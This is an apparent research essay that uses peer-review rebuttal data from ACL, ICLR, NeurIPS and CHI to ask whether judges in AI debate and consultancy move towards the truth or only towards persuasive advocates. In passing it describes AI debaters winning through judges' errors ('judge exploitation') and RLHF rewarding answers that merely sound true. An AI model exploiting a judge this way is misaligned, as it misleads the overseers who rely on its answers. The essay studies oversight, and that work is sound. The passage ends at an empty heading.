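# What conference rebuttal data shows about persuasion and correction in AI debate and oversight

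## How conference rebuttals work and how they compare with AI debate

In computer science, a conference paper counts for about as much as a journal article. The leading conferences take full papers and accept perhaps 15 to 25 percent of them, as Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) note in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*. The organisers send each submission to several reviewers, mostly researchers who publish in the same field, who comment on it and score it. Many conferences then let authors respond in writing, in what is called a rebuttal, before the decision. Reviewers may change their scores after reading it.

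NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and published the reviews of every paper it accepted (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). This created a large natural record of experts arguing their own case before other experts who are short of time.

The record of conference rebuttals is relevant to AI safety researchers because one proposal for supervising very capable AI systems has the systems argue before a human judge and trains them on the judge's verdicts. Whether this works depends on whether judges move towards the truth, or only towards the position of whoever is arguing or towards each other. Peer review provides many examples of reviewers changing their minds, but it is harder to tell whether they moved in the right direction.

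### The review cycle

The 2026 NeurIPS cycle is a fairly typical example. Reviewers had from May 29 to June 25 to write their reviews, according to the timetable in NeurIPS's reviewing guidelines. They gave each paper an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and separately rated their own confidence. In its main track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) also asked them for a few questions whose answers could change their opinion, and encouraged them to state in advance what would raise or lower the score. An area chair, who reads the reviews and the rebuttal and recommends acceptance or rejection, then wrote a first meta-review telling the authors which objections mattered most.

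The authors saw all this on July 22 and had until July 27 to reply to each review in up to 10,000 characters. For the next week, the authors, reviewers and area chair could write to one another. From August 3 to August 10, the reviewers and area chair continued the discussion without the authors, who could no longer see it. Reviewers who had changed their minds had to revise their reviews and explain why. Finally, the area chair wrote a meta-review and went through the decisions with a senior area chair.

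Area chairs consider reviewers' scores but aren't bound by them. NeurIPS tells chairs not to focus too much on scores and to look at the comments instead, though it also tells reviewers that chairs rarely overrule a unanimous panel. So a reviewer can raise a score without affecting the decision, and a rebuttal can persuade the chair even if no scores change.

Conferences differ in how much arguing they allow. CoRL, a robot learning conference, limits authors to a one-page response in 2026, with no replies to individual reviewers and no changes to the paper, according to its *New this year* notice. At CVPR, a computer vision conference, authors may submit one rebuttal, and then reviewers and area chairs talk among themselves. ICML, a general machine learning conference, adds one more round between authors and reviewers but doesn't accept a revised paper. ICLR, also a general machine learning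 conference, lets authors post as many replies as they like and upload new versions of the paper throughout a public discussion of about two weeks.

Score changes are harder to interpret when authors can revise their papers during review. An ICLR reviewer who moves from reject to accept may have judged both versions correctly, with no error to correct. At NeurIPS, reviewers still base their recommendations on the original submission, although rebuttals may report new results.

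Reviewers do this on top of their other work, and Beygelzimer and colleagues note that reviewers at NeurIPS 2021 were unpaid. ICML aimed for five or six submissions per reviewer in 2026. Many reviewers don't take part in the discussion after the rebuttal. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 12,154 reviews at NeurIPS 2016, which found that only 34.4 percent came from reviewers who took part and that 9.8 percent changed in score.

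### Debate and consultancy

Scalable oversight means methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable AI system. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), and when raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, this training rewards answers that merely sound true. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as one of supervising experts who have access to the truth but may not report it accurately. This description also fits people, and most of the paper's experiments used human experts as stand-ins for future AI systems.

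*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Each answers the same question, then they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent names Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of objection and reply until it reaches a point the judge can settle, so the judge never has to survey all the reasons for and against each place. If both agents play well, the line they chose is evidence about the lines they didn't pursue.

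An analogy from complexity theory shows how much the opponent contributes. Suppose the judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning reasonably fast. If a single agent supplies an argument x about a question q, the judge can settle problems of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1". These are the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. If an opponent can reply with y, the first agent needs an x that holds up against every possible y. Irving and colleagues show that with polynomially many alternating turns, optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most theorists think is much larger.

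The proposal assumes that, when real judges rather than algorithms decide a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. Judge exploitation, which some papers call judge hacking, is when a debater wins through the judge's errors rather than by being right.

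Consultancy removes the opponent. Michael and colleagues used it as a baseline: a single expert argues for one of two answers, the right one half of the time, and the judge questions the expert until ready to decide. The questions concerned science fiction stories that the judge had not read. The consultant had twice the space per turn that a debater had, so that the judge could see as much argument either way. They designed it as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model defends falsehoods on purpose. (Their judges were right 84 percent of the time with human debaters and 74 percent with human consultants.)

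Judges also lost points for each extra round. A judge who chose to continue t times and ended with probability x on the right answer scored log₂(x) − 0.05t. Another round was worthwhile only if the judge expected it to raise x by at least about 3.5 percent of its value, for example from 80 percent to 83 percent. Conference reviewers aren't scored this way, but long rebuttals take up their time too.

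### Authors as advocates, reviewers as judges

In a rebuttal, the author is an advocate, a party that argues for one side before a judge, and has an obvious interest in the outcome. Authors may well be sincere. At NeurIPS 2021, the median author gave their paper about a 70 percent chance of acceptance, but only roughly a quarter of papers were accepted, so many authors must have sincerely defended papers that were rejected.

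In a debate, an opponent looks for flaws and a judge decides whether they are real. A conference reviewer does both, finding the flaws and then ruling on the author's answer to them. The author is therefore arguing against an opinion that the judge has already put in writing and attached a score to. Nobody has the task of arguing for rejection. The nearest thing to an opponent is another reviewer who remains unconvinced, but that reviewer gains nothing by winning the argument, and the author cannot see objections raised in the closed part of the discussion.

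This puts the rebuttal closer to consultancy than to debate, though the match is loose in places. Consultants are assigned the wrong answer in exactly half of the cases, while nobody knows how many authors are defending a paper that should be rejected. Reviewers have the whole paper, while the judges in the story experiments saw only the passages that the experts chose to quote. Several reviewers also read one another's opinions, so some may change their view just to conform. Still, the rebuttal record is most direct evidence of how one expert with a stake in the outcome can influence a judge, and much weaker evidence of whether adding a second advocate would help.

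### Persuasion and correction

Persuasion happens when an advocate moves a judge towards the advocate's side, whether or not that side is right. Correction happens when a judge moves from a wrong judgment to a right one. A reviewer who accepts a paper with a broken proof because of the author's rebuttal has been persuaded but not corrected. Correction can also happen without the author persuading anyone, as when a reviewer drops a mistaken objection because a colleague pointed out the mistake.

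For a yes-or-no judgment the bookkeeping is short. Suppose a share p of the judges are right at first. Let the correction rate c be the share of initially wrong judges who end up right, and let the misleading rate m be the share of initially right judges who end up wrong. Afterwards the judges in the right are those who started there and stayed, p(1 − m), plus those who came over, (1 − p)c. Subtracting p gives

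change in accuracy = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)c − p = (1 − p)c − pm

which is positive only if c/m exceeds p/(1 − p). The better the judges are to begin with, the harder this is to satisfy. At p = 0.5 it is enough for c to be larger than m. At p = 0.9 it has to be more than nine times larger, because there are few wrong judges left to correct and a great many right ones to mislead.

The same number of changed verdicts can raise or lower accuracy. Among a hundred reviewers with p = 0.6, 60 start out right and 40 wrong. If c = 0.4 and m = 0.1, 16 of the wrong reviewers become right and 6 of the right ones become wrong, so 22 change their verdicts and accuracy rises by 10 percentage points. If c = 0.1 and m = 0.3, 4 become right and 18 become wrong, so 22 still change their verdicts, but accuracy falls by 14 points.

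Conference statistics mostly report how often scores changed. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) found that the overall score changed after the rebuttal in 29.7 percent of reviews, usually by half a point. According to figures that Liu and colleagues collected, 41 percent of 2,273 rebuttals at CHI 2020, a conference on human-computer interaction, left the paper's mean score unchanged. We can't tell from either number whether selection got better or worse. Some datasets keep only the score after the rebuttal, so nobody can tell from them which reviewers changed their scores.

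Although authors always argue for acceptance, counting upward moves doesn't show whether rebuttals make reviewers more accurate either. An upward move is a correction if the paper deserved to be accepted and a mistake if it did not. Among reviewers who first recommended rejection, p is the share who were right. At a conference that rejects three in four papers, p could easily be high. If it were 0.8, rebuttals would have to persuade the wrongly negative reviewers at four times the rate of the rightly negative ones just for corrections to equal mistakes.

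### Evidence when nobody knows the right answer

Nobody can compute c and m for real conferences, because nobody observes a paper's true quality. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired NeurIPS in 2014, concede in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that they have no ground truth about which papers were the right ones to accept. Some papers may not even have one right verdict. Cortes and Lawrence modelled the 2014 scores, adjusting for some reviewers being harsher than others, and found that about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. Three kinds of evidence still help: experiments with a known answer, a second independent committee, and comparison cases without a rebuttal.

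In an experiment, researchers can set the correct answer. Liu and colleagues wrote a fake paper because they could not control the quality of papers or the strength of rebuttals at a real conference. One group of reviewers scored the paper with a flawed main results figure, then saw the correct figure. A control group saw the correct figure from the start, so its scores show where the first group's scores should end up. Debate experiments similarly use questions with known answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) arranged for about half of their judges to start with a true belief about the general topic and half with a false one. They then tracked reversals in both directions, which comes close to measuring c and m directly.

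Having a second committee review the same papers gives a check on peer review under real conditions. In 2021, NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same 882 papers, and they disagreed about whether to accept 203 of them, or 23 percent. If each paper has a right verdict, one committee was wrong every time they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 11.5 percent. The disagreements don't set an upper limit on the error rate, because both committees can agree and be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence imagine committees that choose papers by the number of references, which would be consistent but not correct. But if rebuttal and discussion bring reviewers closer to the truth, they should also bring two separate committees closer to each other, which can be observed.

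Cases without a rebuttal can indicate which score changes would have happened anyway, but they are rarely a fair sample because of selective engagement, meaning that those who respond differ from those who do not. Under CoRL's *instruction for reviews*, papers that get no score of weak accept or better become candidates for rejection without a rebuttal, so the cases that lack one are weak papers. In the NeurIPS experiment, the organisers asked authors to answer each committee independently, but for 50 papers the authors commented only on the copy with the higher average score. Reviewers may also stay away because authors do not take part, and for that reason *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) excludes papers whose authors took no part from its analysis of rebuttal strategies.

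ICLR 2026 provides a less selective case, though an unplanned one. In the middle of the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing platform and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. After reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment, ICLR (2026) reset all scores to their values before the rebuttal and froze the discussion. This removed the rebuttal's effect from the scores of strong and weak papers alike, but authors had already been free to post rebuttals for weeks.

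## ACL 2018: author responses against the scores of other reviewers

By the end of the rebuttal period, a reviewer has usually read both the author's response and the other reviews, and either could be the reason for a changed score. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to separate the two effects, using data from the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on natural language processing. The researchers assembled the conference's reviews from before and after the rebuttal, for both accepted and rejected papers. They knew of no earlier corpus from a major conference in their field that included all of these.

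### Scores before and after the rebuttal

At ACL 2018, each paper typically had three reviewers, who first worked independently. Each reviewer listed the paper's strengths and weaknesses separately and gave it an overall score from 1 to 6, where 4 meant "worth accepting". Authors then responded to the weaknesses. Only after that could reviewers read the response and one another's reviews, and discuss the paper. The conference accepted 384 of 1,544 papers, or 24.9 percent.

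Of the 3,870 reviews with a score from both stages, 245 had their score go up, 248 had it go down and 3,377 had no change. The mean score was 3.17 at both stages. Gao and colleagues also give the counts for each pair of first and final scores, which add up as follows.

| First score | Reviews | Went up | Went down | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | 22 | 0 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 943 | 80 | 3 | 8.8% |
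| 3 | 982 | 106 | 33 | 14.2% |
| 4 | 1,179 | 36 | 134 | 14.4% |
| 5 | 471 | 1 | 76 | 16.3% |
| 6 | 13 | 0 | 2 | 15.4% |

Low scores rose and high scores fell. The ACL totals look more like reviewers moving towards one another than authors simply winning them over. If reviewers were converging, rises and falls would roughly cancel, because harsh reviewers would go up and generous ones would come down. We'd expect more rises than falls if authors were simply persuading reviewers, which is the pattern at ICLR in recent years. The totals don't rule out persuasion by authors, since good responses could have raised some scores while weak responses, or another reviewer's objection, lowered others.

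Missing consent limits any analysis of the responses themselves. About 85 percent of reviewers agreed to share their reviews, but only 31 percent of authors agreed to share their responses, even though the form made sharing the default. Authors chose when they entered their response, after seeing the reviews but before the decision, so those with harsh reviews and a weak answer may well have opted out. In the sample for Gao and colleagues' main analysis, about 10 percent of scores rose and 8 percent fell, compared with 6.3 and 6.4 percent in the whole corpus. Part of that difference comes from leaving out papers whose authors never responded, but the sample probably also overrepresents successful rebuttals.

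### Predicting which reviewers would move

Gao and colleagues built a model to classify each review by whether the reviewer raised, lowered or kept the score. They used 791 reviews of papers that had an author response and at least three shared reviews.

The model used two kinds of features. The score features included the reviewer's own first score, the mean, highest and lowest of the other reviewers' scores, the differences between these, and how confident the reviewers were. The text features described the author's response: its length, how close it was in meaning to the review, and how specific, polite and convincing its sentences were. After discarding the less informative half of the features and any near-duplicates, Gao and colleagues fitted a multinomial logistic regression, which gives each class a probability proportional to exp(b + w·x), where x is the list of features, w the weights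 for that class and b a constant. They split the data into ten parts, tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine, and repeated the whole procedure 5,000 times.

Accuracy would be a poor measure here because always predicting "keep" is right 82 percent of the time. They used macro F1 instead. For each class, precision P is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall R is the share of actual cases of that class that the model identifies. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 across the three classes. Always predicting "keep" scores 0.903 on that class and zero on the other two, so its macro F1 is 0.301.

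| Information used | All papers | Borderline papers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' scores only | 0.526 | 0.495 |
| Author's response only | 0.336 | 0.343 |
| Both | 0.540 | 0.522 |
| Always guessing "keep" | 0.301 | 0.297 |

Most of the model's predictive performance came from the reviewers' scores. Adding the author response raised macro F1 by 0.014 across all papers and by 0.027 for borderline papers, which Gao and colleagues defined as those with an average initial score between 3 and 4.5. Both gains were statistically significant.

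These gains came entirely from predicting score decreases. On borderline papers, the response text raised F1 for decreases from 0.302 to 0.418, while F1 for increases fell from 0.394 to 0.376. The borderline set had only 48 decreases, so I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers.

The model is also poor at predicting which reviewers will change their scores. With all features included, its predictions of an increase were right 30 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues write that a reviewer's final score is "largely determined" by the first score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores, but this is true mainly because 87 percent of reviewers never changed their scores.

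The gap between the other reviewers' mean score and the reviewer's own had the largest weights, at 1.044 for raising the score, 0.221 for keeping it and −1.265 for lowering it. If the gap is in score points, each extra point multiplies the odds of raising rather than keeping by exp(1.044 − 0.221), or about 2.3, and the odds of lowering rather than keeping by exp(−1.265 − 0.221), or about 0.23. A reviewer who gave a 3 when the others averaged 4 was therefore much more likely to raise the score, and much less likely to lower it, than one who agreed with the others. Reviewers' confidence made no clear difference, although in laboratory studies people often move towards whoever is most confident.

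### What in a response seemed to matter

On borderline papers, three properties of the response had weights above 0.2 for a score increase: how specific it was (0.293), how convincing its least convincing sentence was (0.224), and how closely it matched the review (0.214). The gap in scores had a weight of 0.855. The politeness of the most polite sentence had a weight of −0.192 for a decrease but only 0.016 for an increase, so a rude reply might lower a score, but extra thanks did almost nothing to raise it. Gao and colleagues regard any role for politeness as a flaw in the process, since it has nothing to do with the quality of the paper.

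Gao and colleagues measured specificity, politeness and convincingness with models trained on other kinds of text. The specificity model was trained on news articles, the politeness model on Wikipedia and StackExchange, and the convincingness model on web debate forums. To check the models, three annotators compared 15 pairs of sentences for each property. Their majority choice matched the specificity model 93 percent of the time, the politeness model 87 percent and the convincingness model only 67 percent, where chance is 50 percent. The ten sentences that the convincingness model rated highest included a promise to "strive to improve the presentation quality". When Gao and colleagues read about 300 answers themselves, they marked vague promises like this as weak. The strong answers cited line numbers and figures, and often disagreed with the reviewer and explained why.

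So the small weights for text show only that these rough measures predicted little. None of them captures whether the author was right about the disputed point, which is what we most want to know. The reviewers' scores, however, enter the model without measurement error, so the comparison favours them.

Some reviewers may not have read the response. There is no figure for 2018, but Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues (2023) found in *Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* that reviewers marked the response as read in only 57.3 percent of review forms. Others may have read it without ticking the box. A reviewer who skips the response can still look at the other reviewers' scores, and this alone would make those scores a better predictor than the response.

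### Why reviewers moved towards each other

Gao and colleagues attributed the movement towards the mean to "peer pressure" and conformity bias. Nihar Shah, who studies peer review, objected that the data show only a correlation and that the term was misleading. In *Additional Notes*, a later clarification, Gao, Eger and colleagues accepted that the wording could be misread. They had used "peer pressure" to mean any influence from the other reviews, including their arguments. That covers a reviewer who learns of a flaw in a proof from a colleague's review, as well as one who just doesn't like being the odd one out. Only the second is conformity in the sense of moving towards others' judgments because others hold them. To separate the two effects, Gao and colleagues suggest showing some reviewers only the scores and others only the comments.

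Area chairs also pushed for agreement. They started discussions of papers whose scores diverged, and often started none for the others. Reviewers or chairs posted at least one message on 81 percent of long papers with average scores between 3 and 4, but on only 36 percent of those with averages below 2.

A successful rebuttal can also look exactly like conformity. Suppose two reviewers give a paper 5 and a third gives it 2 after misreading a table. The author points out the mistake, and the third reviewer raises the score to 5. The author's argument caused the change, but in the data a reviewer far below the others has moved to their score, as the gap between them would have predicted. This may be common, because an objection that only one reviewer holds is more likely than a shared one to rest on a misreading, so the gap partly measures who was wrong to begin with.

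The ACL data show that reviewers' scores converge, and that the other reviewers' scores predict these changes much better than crude features of the author's response do. The data don't show whether the convergence is a bias or a sensible pooling of information. Gao and colleagues interpreted it as a bias, and proposed that reviewers see only the author's response and leave the area chair to weigh the conflicting reviews.

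### Score changes without a rebuttal

If author responses cause score changes, scores should change less when authors don't respond. *Rebutting Rebuttals* (Dershowitz and Verma, Communications of the ACM) makes this comparison. It had less information to use than the first study because the *ACL-18 Numerical Peer Review Dataset* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2021) includes scores and metadata but leaves out the texts, due to concerns that people had felt pressured to consent.

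Dershowitz and Verma counted 348 papers without a rebuttal. Reviewers changed 8 percent of the scores on these papers, compared with 13 percent across the conference. (Taking these papers out of the total leaves about 14 percent for papers with a rebuttal.) They concluded that about half of all changes had a cause other than the rebuttal, such as reading the other reviews.

Papers without a rebuttal mostly had low initial scores, with a mean of 2.4, and reviewers rarely revise very low scores whatever the author does. Dershowitz and Verma therefore compared papers within the same score range, and found no significant difference between those with and without a rebuttal (p = 0.25, 0.76 and 0.51 in the three ranges they tested). This supports their case, but few authors with middling scores skipped the rebuttal, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. A missing rebuttal can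 also affect scores. On rejected papers without one, 34 of the 49 score changes were downwards, and some reviewers may have taken the lack of an answer as a concession.

A more serious problem is that the comparison group, which was supposed to contain only papers without a response, may include many that had one. The programme chairs of ACL 2018 counted 206 papers without a response, while Dershowitz and Verma counted 348. The chairs found a change of any kind, in scores or comments, for only 24 of their 206, whereas Dershowitz and Verma found changed scores for 54 of their 348. If the chairs' count is right, at least 30 of those 54 papers did have a response.

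The chairs' own figures suggest a larger effect. Reviewers changed a score or a comment for 51.2 percent of papers with a response and 11.7 percent of papers without one. The chairs took this as a sign that responses have an effect, though not always a positive one. But they didn't adjust for first scores, so their comparison probably exaggerates the effect. In both analyses, some scores change without an author response, so a raw count of score changes overstates how much authors persuade. The estimate that half of the changes would have happened anyway is much less certain.

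### Counting effective rebuttals

Dershowitz and Verma also tried to count the rebuttals that got a paper accepted. They called a rebuttal "effective" if it met six conditions:

1. The author submitted a rebuttal.
2. The conference accepted the paper.
3. The mean score of the original reviewers rose by at least 0.1.
4. No reviewer lowered a score.
5. No late review arrived with an above-average score.
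6. At least one reviewer raised a score so that it ended further from the old mean than it began.

Only 24 papers, or 1.6 percent of submissions, passed. Eight or nine of these would probably have got in anyway, which leaves about 1 percent of submissions.

Of 100 accepted papers with a rebuttal and a higher mean, the fourth and fifth conditions remove 12 and the sixth removes another 64. Dershowitz and Verma wanted to exclude reviewers who were only conforming to their colleagues, but the sixth condition also excludes the reviewer in the earlier example who misread a table. The first scores are 5, 5 and 2, with a mean of 4. When the third reviewer moves from 2 to 5, the distance from that mean shrinks from 2 points to 1, so the rebuttal doesn't count. To pass, this reviewer would have to give a score above 6, which is the top of the scale.

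In general, a reviewer who starts at s, below a mean of μ, has to finish above 2μ − s to pass the test, while one who starts at or above the mean passes with any increase. The test therefore counts rebuttals that make a supporter more enthusiastic but excludes most of those that bring a mistaken critic up to the other reviewers' scores. This is nearly the opposite of what a test for corrections should do.

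Without the sixth condition, 88 papers pass, or 5.7 percent of submissions. Many of those were already likely to be accepted. Dershowitz and Verma list 80 accepted papers whose scores rose noticeably after a rebuttal. Judging by how often papers with the same initial score were accepted, 29 of them started with a better than 87 percent chance, 30 with a better than even chance, and 21 with less than a 23 percent chance. Those 21 are 1.4 percent of submissions. So their broader conclusion, that rebuttals changed few decisions at ACL, doesn't depend on the sixth condition, which seems wrong.

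Dershowitz and Verma applied the same test to CHI, the conference on human-computer interaction. In 2020, 344 of 3,125 submissions passed. They judged that 229 of these would have been accepted without their rebuttals, leaving 115, or 3.7 percent of submissions. In 2021 the figure was 103 of 2,844, or 3.6 percent. These are probably underestimates, because they based that judgment on the acceptance rate at each first score, which already includes papers accepted because of their rebuttals. Another error inflates the figures, since a paper can pass all six conditions when another reviewer's argument, rather than the author's, changed someone's mind.

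CHI's scores did move in the authors' favour. CHI 2020's *The effect of rebuttals* reports that the mean for papers with a rebuttal rose from 2.63 to 2.79. Of the 183 papers whose mean moved by half a point or more, 146 went up and 37 went down. Only 11 accepted papers began below 2.50 and then gained from the rebuttal. The chairs noted that authors had written about 1.8 million words of rebuttals and wondered whether it was worth the effort. CHI has since replaced rebuttals with a revise-and-resubmit process.

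An effective rebuttal in this sense has persuaded the reviewers, but it may not have corrected them.

### Score changes and decisions

Gao and colleagues agree with Dershowitz and Verma that reviewers respond strongly to one another, but the two teams disagree about whether the resulting score changes affect decisions. ACL accepted 49.8 percent of papers with at least one raised score, 22.8 percent of those with no change and 7.2 percent of those with at least one lowered score. Gao and colleagues concluded that score changes have a large impact on the outcome. Dershowitz and Verma call this conclusion unwarranted. They argue that reviewers often adjust a score to fit a decision the group is already heading towards, and that papers with raised scores tend to have higher averages anyway.

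I think the objection is right, though it doesn't show that the impact is small. ACL accepted 70.7 percent of long papers with an average score between 4 and 5, but only 7.6 percent of those between 3 and 4, so one reviewer's extra point could matter a great deal. But ACL's area chairs, like those at NeurIPS, were told not to go by the scores alone, so a good argument could have changed the score and persuaded the chair separately. Showing chairs the old scores for a random half of papers could test whether the score change itself affects decisions. Dershowitz and Verma suggest an easier step, requiring reviewers to pick a reason from a list whenever they change a score.

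*From peer review nuances to best practices* covers 3,006 reviews from EMNLP 2025, a more recent natural language processing conference that used a shared reviewing service called ACL Rolling Review. Reviewers scored in half points, and 65.6 percent of the half-point changes were between 2.5 and 3.0 or between 3.0 and 3.5. These are the steps at which a recommendation can change, because 3 means acceptance to a companion publication called Findings and 3.5 is borderline for the main conference.

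Score changes that cross one of these boundaries are weak evidence for what Gao and colleagues suggested about ACL, that reviewers pay more attention when a decision is at stake. At EMNLP, about 71 percent of first scores lay within half a point of a single value. If that value was 3.0, as seems likely, most half-point changes would cross a boundary even if reviewers gave the boundaries no thought. Comparing how often reviewers moved from each starting score is a better check. At ACL 2018, about 14 percent of those who started at 3 or 4 changed their scores, as did 16 percent of those who started at 5, well above the borderline. Reviewers who started at 1 or 2 changed their scores least often.

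## ICLR 2022 to 2026: which reviewers engage and which scores move

ACL gave authors one response in 2018, whereas ICLR authors can keep replying and revising throughout the discussion. ICLR also publishes the reviews and replies for both accepted and rejected papers. But OpenReview, the website that hosts the process, displays only each reviewer's latest score, so researchers have to save the first scores before reviewers change them.

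In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) archived the scores of about 73,000 ICLR 2024 and 2025 reviews when the reviews came out, then compared them with the final scores.

### Most changes are upwards

In 2025, 10,728 of 46,353 reviews ended with a higher score, 640 with a lower one and 34,985 with the same one. That is almost 17 rises for every fall, up from 13 in 2024. At ACL 2018, rises and falls nearly cancelled out. Reviewers who raised their scores in 2025 went from an average of 4.64 to 6.34. ICLR used the scores 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and the most common change was from 5 (marginally below the acceptance threshold) to 6 (marginally above it).

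The pattern goes back at least to 2022. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (Huang, Huang et al., 2023) covers 3,338 papers from ICLR 2022, and the average score rose after the rebuttal for 43.6 percent of them. The share was 42 percent in 2024 and 51 percent in 2025. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) excludes withdrawn papers, whose reviewers have little reason to update their reviews. Among the remaining papers, 81 percent of scores stayed the same in 2023 and 69 percent in 2025.

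As at ACL, reviewers who start below their colleagues are the most likely to raise their scores. In 2025, half of the scores more than 2.5 points below the paper's other reviews rose, but only one in twenty of those at least 2.5 points above the others fell. If reviewers were only moving towards each other's scores, the changes wouldn't be so one-sided, so something else must be pushing scores up. Persuasion by authors is a likely cause, since they have good reason to focus on the harsh reviewers and leave the generous ones alone. Reviewers may also find it awkward to lower a score when the author has just done two weeks of extra work.

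The other reviewers still influence scores. Kargaran and colleagues found that many score changes, mostly increases, came within an hour of the reviews' release, when reviewers could already read each other's reviews but authors had had little time to reply. The average gap between two reviewers' scores for the same paper shrank by 9 percent over the 2025 rebuttal period, with a drop of 48 percent for papers chosen for oral presentation and 6 percent for rejected papers. Kargaran and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers of strong papers influence each other most. Selection could equally explain it, because a paper is more likely to be chosen for an oral if its harshest reviewer raises their score.

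Kargaran and colleagues also ranked the papers by average score before and after the rebuttal, because no paper would gain an advantage if every score rose by the same amount. ICLR accepts roughly 30 percent of papers. Close to 20 percent of the papers in the top 30 percent before the rebuttal lost their place, so about 6 percent of all papers dropped out and another 6 percent replaced them. For ACL 2018, Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that score changes probably affected the acceptance of 6.6 percent of papers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because ICLR's area chairs don't accept papers by rank alone, but the rebuttal seems to have more influence on which papers are in contention at ICLR than at ACL.

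Few of the displaced papers can have lost their place because their own scores fell. In 2025, between 600 and 700 papers left the top 30 percent, but only 377 papers at any rank had a lower average after the rebuttal, and most of those probably started outside the top group. Papers whose scores rose overtook the rest. An author who persuades no reviewers therefore loses ground to authors who do, regardless of which paper is better.

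### Possible reasons for the difference from ACL

Some reviewers raise their scores because the paper has improved. Huang and colleagues counted an average of 5.4 revisions per accepted paper at ICLR 2022 and 3.1 per rejected paper. Part of that gap may come from final versions uploaded after acceptance, since decisions came out in January and the second round of data collection was in March. Nobody can tell from the scores which ones went up because the paper got better.

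New experiments raise the same difficulty, and authors sometimes only promise them, so a reviewer may raise a score for work that never appears. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for research, cites an audit of ICLR 2025 in which authors made an average of 11.8 commitments per paper during the rebuttal. They failed to keep about a quarter of these in the final version, and missing experiments were among the most common omissions.

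Longer exchanges may also help raise scores. In 2025, exchanges averaged 2.2 turns for reviews whose score rose and 1.5 for those whose score stayed the same. Over several turns, an author can find out what would satisfy a particular reviewer and supply it. This can help clear up a reviewer's misunderstanding, but it can also help a persistent author who is wrong. ACL's single response gave less room for either.

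It's also possible that some ICLR reviewers give low initial scores on purpose, to leave room to reward a good response. Scores would then rise often and rarely fall, even if nobody's opinion of the paper changed.

No study has tested these explanations against each other, and the two conferences also differ in field, year and scoring scale. ICLR's format can't be the full explanation, because score increases became more common there between 2023 and 2025 while the rating scale and review form stayed the same.

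### Reviewers who take part in the discussion

Reviewers who joined the discussion were far more likely to raise their scores. In 2025, reviewers joined the discussion in 86.9 percent of cases where their score rose, 66.4 percent where it fell and 39.1 percent where it didn't change. The share of participating reviewers who changed their scores can be calculated from these percentages and the number of reviews in each group.

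| Score after the rebuttal | All reviews | Reviewer took part | Reviewer did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 10,728 (23.1%) | 9,320 (39.8%) | 1,408 (6.1%) |
| Lower | 640 (1.4%) | 425 (1.8%) | 215 (0.9%) |
| Unchanged | 34,985 (75.5%) | 13,669 (58.4%) | 21,316 (92.9%) |
| Total | 46,353 | 23,414 | 22,939 |

About 40 percent of reviewers who took part in the discussion raised their score, against about 6 percent of the rest. This gap doesn't show that discussion makes reviewers six times as likely to raise their score, or that a conference could get many more raises by making everyone take part.

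A reviewer's message may be a result of the score change. A reviewer who decides to raise the score after reading the rebuttal, and only then posts a short note of thanks, still counts as having taken part. One who remains unconvinced may see no need to write anything.

Many non-participating reviewers also had no author reply to respond to. In 2025, authors did not reply to 27 percent of reviews. About a quarter of papers were withdrawn, mostly ones with low scores. If none of the reviewers without a reply participated, they make up about half of the non-participants, and excluding them increases the share of non-participants who raised their scores from 6 to about 9 percent.

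Finally, the reviewers who take part may be those who are more willing to change their minds. This selective engagement can produce the whole pattern by itself. Suppose posting a message has no effect on scores. Suppose also that 30 percent of reviewers are open to persuasion and raise their score 70 percent of the time after reading a rebuttal, while the other 70 percent of reviewers raise it 3 percent of the time. If 92 percent of the open reviewers post but only 33 percent of the others do, then about 40 percent of those who post will raise their score and about 6 percent of those who don't, as at ICLR.

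Between 2024 and 2025, the share of reviewers taking part in discussion rose from 40 to 51 percent. If the newcomers were mostly reluctant reviewers responding to reminders, and discussion had no effect on them, the share of participants who raised their scores should have fallen. It rose instead, from 35 to 40 percent, so this extreme case is unlikely. But score raises also became slightly more common among reviewers who stayed silent, so reviewers may just have been more generous in 2025.

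### A randomized trial of feedback to reviewers

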